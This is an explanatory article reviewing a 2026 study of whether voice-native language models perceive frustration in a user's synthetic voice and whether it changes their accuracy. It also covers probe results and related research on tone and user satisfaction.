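Luo and colleagues calculate sensitivity to the words the same way, but change the words and hold the voice constant. For accuracy, they compare clips that have frustration only in the voice, or only in the words, to fully neutral clips.

They count frustration as perceived if the sensitivity exceeds 10 percentage points. They count behaviour as changed if accuracy moves by more than 5 points in either direction and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. There are four possible outcomes:

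| | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy changed |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration perceived | Genuine robustness | Affect-driven drift |
| Frustration not perceived | Unperceived invariance | Unperceived sensitivity |

Gemini 3.8 Flash shows unperceived invariance to the voice and genuine robustness to the words. The frustrated voice raised the share of clips it labelled "frustrated" from 0.5% to 0.8% when the words were neutral, and from 70.0% to 72.5% when they were frustrated. Its voice sensitivity is the average of those two increases, 1.4 points, which is far below the threshold. Its accuracy on the fully neutral clips was 84.2%, and the frustrated voice changed that by +0.6 points (interval −2.0 to +3.2). Its sensitivity to the words was 71 points, and frustrated words changed its accuracy by −0.6 points (−3.7 to +2.6).

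The 10-point threshold is based on results from human listeners. Nine of the ten who took the same tone test were individually better than chance, with sensitivities of 26 to 38 points, and the tenth had a sensitivity of 8. Any threshold between 3.4 and 40.6 points would leave all eight models' classifications unchanged. The choice of a 5-point margin matters slightly more, because ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite would count as drifting under frustrated words if the margin were below 3.9 points.

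### What the models reported and what people heard

Luo and colleagues ran the models in October 2026. The table gives percentages, except for the effect of the voice, which is in percentage points. "Acted anger" is the share of strongly angry RAVDESS recordings that a model labelled as frustrated.

| Model | Accuracy, all neutral | Effect of frustrated voice on accuracy | Labelled frustrated: all neutral | Labelled frustrated: voice only | Labelled frustrated: words only | Labelled frustrated: both | Acted anger |
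|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.2 | +0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.1 | +3.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 76.5 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 60.2 | 66.1 | 95.8 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 71.0 | +7.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 94.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 75.1 | −2.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 100.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 64.7 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 20.8 |
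| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 31.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 72.6 |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 22.5 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 96.9 |

When the words were neutral and the voice was frustrated, no model answered "frustrated" for more than 3.1% of the clips. The models gave that answer for 40–75% of the clips in which frustrated words were read in a calm voice, despite an instruction in the question to ignore the words. These answers are wrong about the tone, but they show that the models had detected the frustration in the wording.

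The acted recordings show that seven of the eight models can hear at least some emotion in a voice, so a complete inability to do so can't explain their results on the milder voice. These seven called 73–100% of the angry clips frustrated and never called a neutral clip frustrated. The eighth, Muse Spark 1.3, missed about four in five of the angry clips, so its failure on the milder voice may be part of a more general weakness.

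Luo and colleagues checked that people could hear the frustration by playing ten listeners the first 15 seconds of 100 clips with neutral words. The listeners called 56% of the frustrated-voice excerpts and 25% of the neutral-voice ones frustrated, and 65.3% of their judgments were right (interval 61.1% to 69.5%). The eight models scored 48–50% on the same excerpts. Frustrated wording raised people's rate of "frustrated" labels by 13 points, compared with 42 to 60 points for the models.

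The listeners had an advantage over the models because each heard more than a hundred excerpts in a row, with both voices mixed together, and could adjust to how expressive this synthesiser tends to be. A model judged each clip with nothing to compare it to, and may apply the word "frustrated" only to stronger cases. Luo and colleagues partly addressed this by giving Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro both readings of a neutral script and asking which sounded more frustrated. Gemini was right 50% of the time and MiMo 53%. But Gemini chose the second clip in 94% of trials, so its score may reflect trouble with the format as much as trouble hearing the difference.

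They also offered these two models a wider choice of labels: neutral, frustrated, angry, sad or happy. Neither labelled more than 2% of clips frustrated, angry or sad. This makes it less likely that the models detected irritation but would have labelled it with a different word.

### What remains inside the two open models

Luo and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-Omni and Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio, the two models they could run themselves. For each neutral script, a probe scored the calm and frustrated readings, and was right if it scored the frustrated one higher. The frustrated reading was shorter in 234 of the 353 tasks, so a probe that measured only length could have been right 66% of the time. To remove this advantage, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for pairs in which the frustrated clip was shorter and pairs in which it was longer, then averaged the two, so that a probe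 measuring only length would score 50%.

| Stage | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the audio encoder | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| What the encoder side passes on | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Language model, where it produces the answer | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 18 ordinary measurements of the sound | 0.67 | 0.67 |

These scores are modest, but the signal is also weak. Under the usual statistical model of detection, human listeners would be right about 72% of the time when comparing two clips, which is not far above the probes' scores.

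The study's title, *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, fits Qwen2.5-Omni better than MiMo-Audio. Qwen's last layer still had some information about the voice at the point where the model answers, yet the model labelled none of the frustrated-voice clips as frustrated. The apparent decline from 0.67 to 0.61 is within the margin of error. In MiMo-Audio, most of the loss came earlier, when the model compressed the sound into the codes that its language model takes as input. Some information about the voice remained, since a probe on the middle of the language model reached 0.59 after Luo and colleagues removed the influence of the 18 measurements and clip length.

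A probe that separates the two readings may have learned how Doubao TTS responds to one instruction, for example by speaking faster, rather than how frustration sounds. Testing the same probes on speech from frustrated people, or from another synthesiser, would help to settle this.

For the six proprietary models, evidence that the voice registers at all can come only from their answers. Luo and colleagues note that the voice sometimes changed the label when the words already expressed frustration. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the voice lowered the share of "frustrated" labels by 4.5 points in the quarter of tasks where the two voices differed least in arousal, and raised it by 9.1 points in the quarter where they differed most. MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni showed similar increases, while the other five models showed no clear increase. Luo and colleagues suggest that models use vocal evidence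 once the words raise the possibility of frustration.

A simpler explanation is that the same small effect changes the probability of a label more when the decision is close. Suppose a frustrated voice always multiplies the odds of a "frustrated" label by 1.35. A model that starts at 70% would go up to 76%, but one that starts at 0.5% would only reach 0.7%. The voice would seem to matter only when the words agreed, even though it had the same effect on the odds in both cases.

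### Unchanged accuracy and one exception

For seven of the eight models, the interval for the voice's effect on accuracy includes zero, but this doesn't show that the voice had no effect. The whole interval lies within 5 points of zero only for Gemini 3.8 Flash, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni. For Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite it runs from −6.3 to +0.9, so the voice could still be lowering accuracy enough for users to notice.

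The two open models also had little accuracy to lose when the user was frustrated. MiMo-Audio solved 5.3% of the maths problems in the fully neutral version and scored 21.4% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

MiMo-V2.6-Flash is the exception. Its accuracy was 7.7 points higher with the frustrated voice than with the calm one (interval +3.0 to +12.2), with gains on all four benchmarks. Its voice sensitivity was only 1.4 points, which puts it under unperceived sensitivity. It got 36 tasks right only in the frustrated voice and 13 right only in the calm voice. The result remained significant after correcting for the study's 24 accuracy comparisons, so chance alone would be fairly unlikely to produce it.

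Nobody has explained the gain. It disappeared when the words also expressed frustration, which counts against the idea that the frustrated voice is simply easier to understand. The results for each benchmark also imply that only about 305 of the 353 tasks had usable answers in both voices, and the missing ones could have biased the comparison. Repeating the test several times with the same clips would be an easy first check.

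Luo and colleagues also looked for changes in style on the IFEval tasks. Neither the voice nor the wording detectably changed the length of the replies or how often they included phrases such as "sorry" or "I understand". However, the models had been told to answer the task exactly, which leaves little room for sympathy. This result may not hold for other kinds of behaviour, since emotional delivery can affect whether a model refuses a request.

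### One synthetic voice and one mild emotion

The biggest doubt about the study is whether the voice carried enough frustration to detect. The synthesiser's instructions specified strong frustration, but the result was mild. Software that rates arousal scored the frustrated reading higher than the calm one in 76% of pairs, but the average difference was small. A second recogniser, emotion2vec+, labelled 82% of the frustrated-voice clips neutral, compared with 85% of the calm ones.

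That 82% is less damaging than it looks, because the recogniser has no label for frustration. Its closest option was probably "angry", which would be too strong for many of these clips. The recogniser may also be unreliable on synthetic speech. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a related version of emotion2vec on human recordings. It identified the emotion in 99.6% of human TESS recordings but only 15.3% of synthesised versions, even though annotators had removed the synthetic clips whose emotion was unclear.

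If synthetic speech can mislead a recogniser, it might mislead speech language models too, and they might do better with real users. Ge and colleagues' own figures give little support to this for Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.5% on the synthesised TESS clips and 22.1% on the human ones, and it also did better on synthesised versions of IEMOCAP. (The removal of unclear synthetic clips will have helped.)

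Luo and colleagues' main answer is that people heard the frustration and the models did not report it. They also argue that mild frustration is the realistic case, because people talking to machines are usually quieter and less intense than actors performing anger. They accept that the study covers only one emotion at one intensity, in English speech from one synthesiser, and that real frustrated people may sound different from the synthesised speech.

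*Beyond Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the argument about intensity. In the study, 49 people used three voice assistants, two of which were deliberately slow, noisy and unhelpful. In sessions they rated badly, users spoke more quietly and with less steady pitch and loudness. The frustrated voice in VoxAFFECT is faster than the calm one and about equally loud, so it may be realistic in intensity but still differ in some ways from how a fed-up user sounds.

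*Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct check by testing frustration detection on real calls between patients and an automated caller after eye treatment. Most of the researchers work for Ufonia, the company behind the study. About 59% of patients' turns in the company's calls are one or two words long, so a transcript gives little evidence of how the patient feels. In one pair of calls, both patients answered "Some of the time", but annotators heard frustration in only one of them.

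The larger test set had 714 turns from 30 calls, including 39 one-word turns that annotators had labelled frustrated. Each of five models flagged only 3 or 4 of these from the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 from the audio when the prompt asked it to attend to delivery, but only 4 with the general prompt used for the transcript. So at least one model can pick up real frustration in very short turns if it is told to attend to delivery.

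Newer models did not do better. With prompts written for each kind of input, Gemini 3.8 Flash's balanced accuracy was 3.5 points lower with the audio than with the transcript. For two small open models, one of them Qwen2.5-Omni, it was 8.6 and 10.6 points lower. This makes it harder to attribute Luo and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni to synthetic speech. The two studies' numbers can't be compared directly, though, because Michael and colleagues chose calls likely to contain frustration, and their annotators could listen to the surrounding conversation while the models were given each turn alone.

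### Does tone predict satisfaction?

Missing a user's frustration matters more if tone indicates how satisfied the user is. *It's not only what is said, but how* (Ravi, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports three laboratory experiments in which 97, 97 and 109 participants used voice assistants on different devices and for different tasks. The emotions that users expressed through their tone and words helped explain differences in satisfaction. Luo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that tone predicts satisfaction beyond what the words do.

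Ma and colleagues trained a classifier to sort sessions into good, neutral and bad from acoustic features. It was correct about 76% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. That is a strong result for such a small study, but the classifier may have learned partly from the assistants' behaviour. The features included the share of the session that the user spent talking, and one assistant waited nine seconds before each reply, which lowers that share and makes the session longer. Individual voice features correlated only weakly with satisfaction, around −0.25 at most, and none of the correlations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of features tested.

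The largest set of ordinary conversations comes from Amazon. In *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, Kim, Levy and Liu (2020) had annotators rate how satisfied users sounded in 952 conversations with Alexa chatbots, and compared the ratings with the scores users gave afterwards. The correlation was 0.28, so a system that relied on such ratings would often be wrong about an individual user. The annotators judged tone and words together, so tone alone might do worse. Their ratings of arousal were almost uncorrelated with users' scores (0.04), probably because delighted and angry people both sound excited. A voice agent that learned to detect only the rise in arousal in VoxAFFECT's frustrated voice would therefore still be poor at identifying dissatisfied users.
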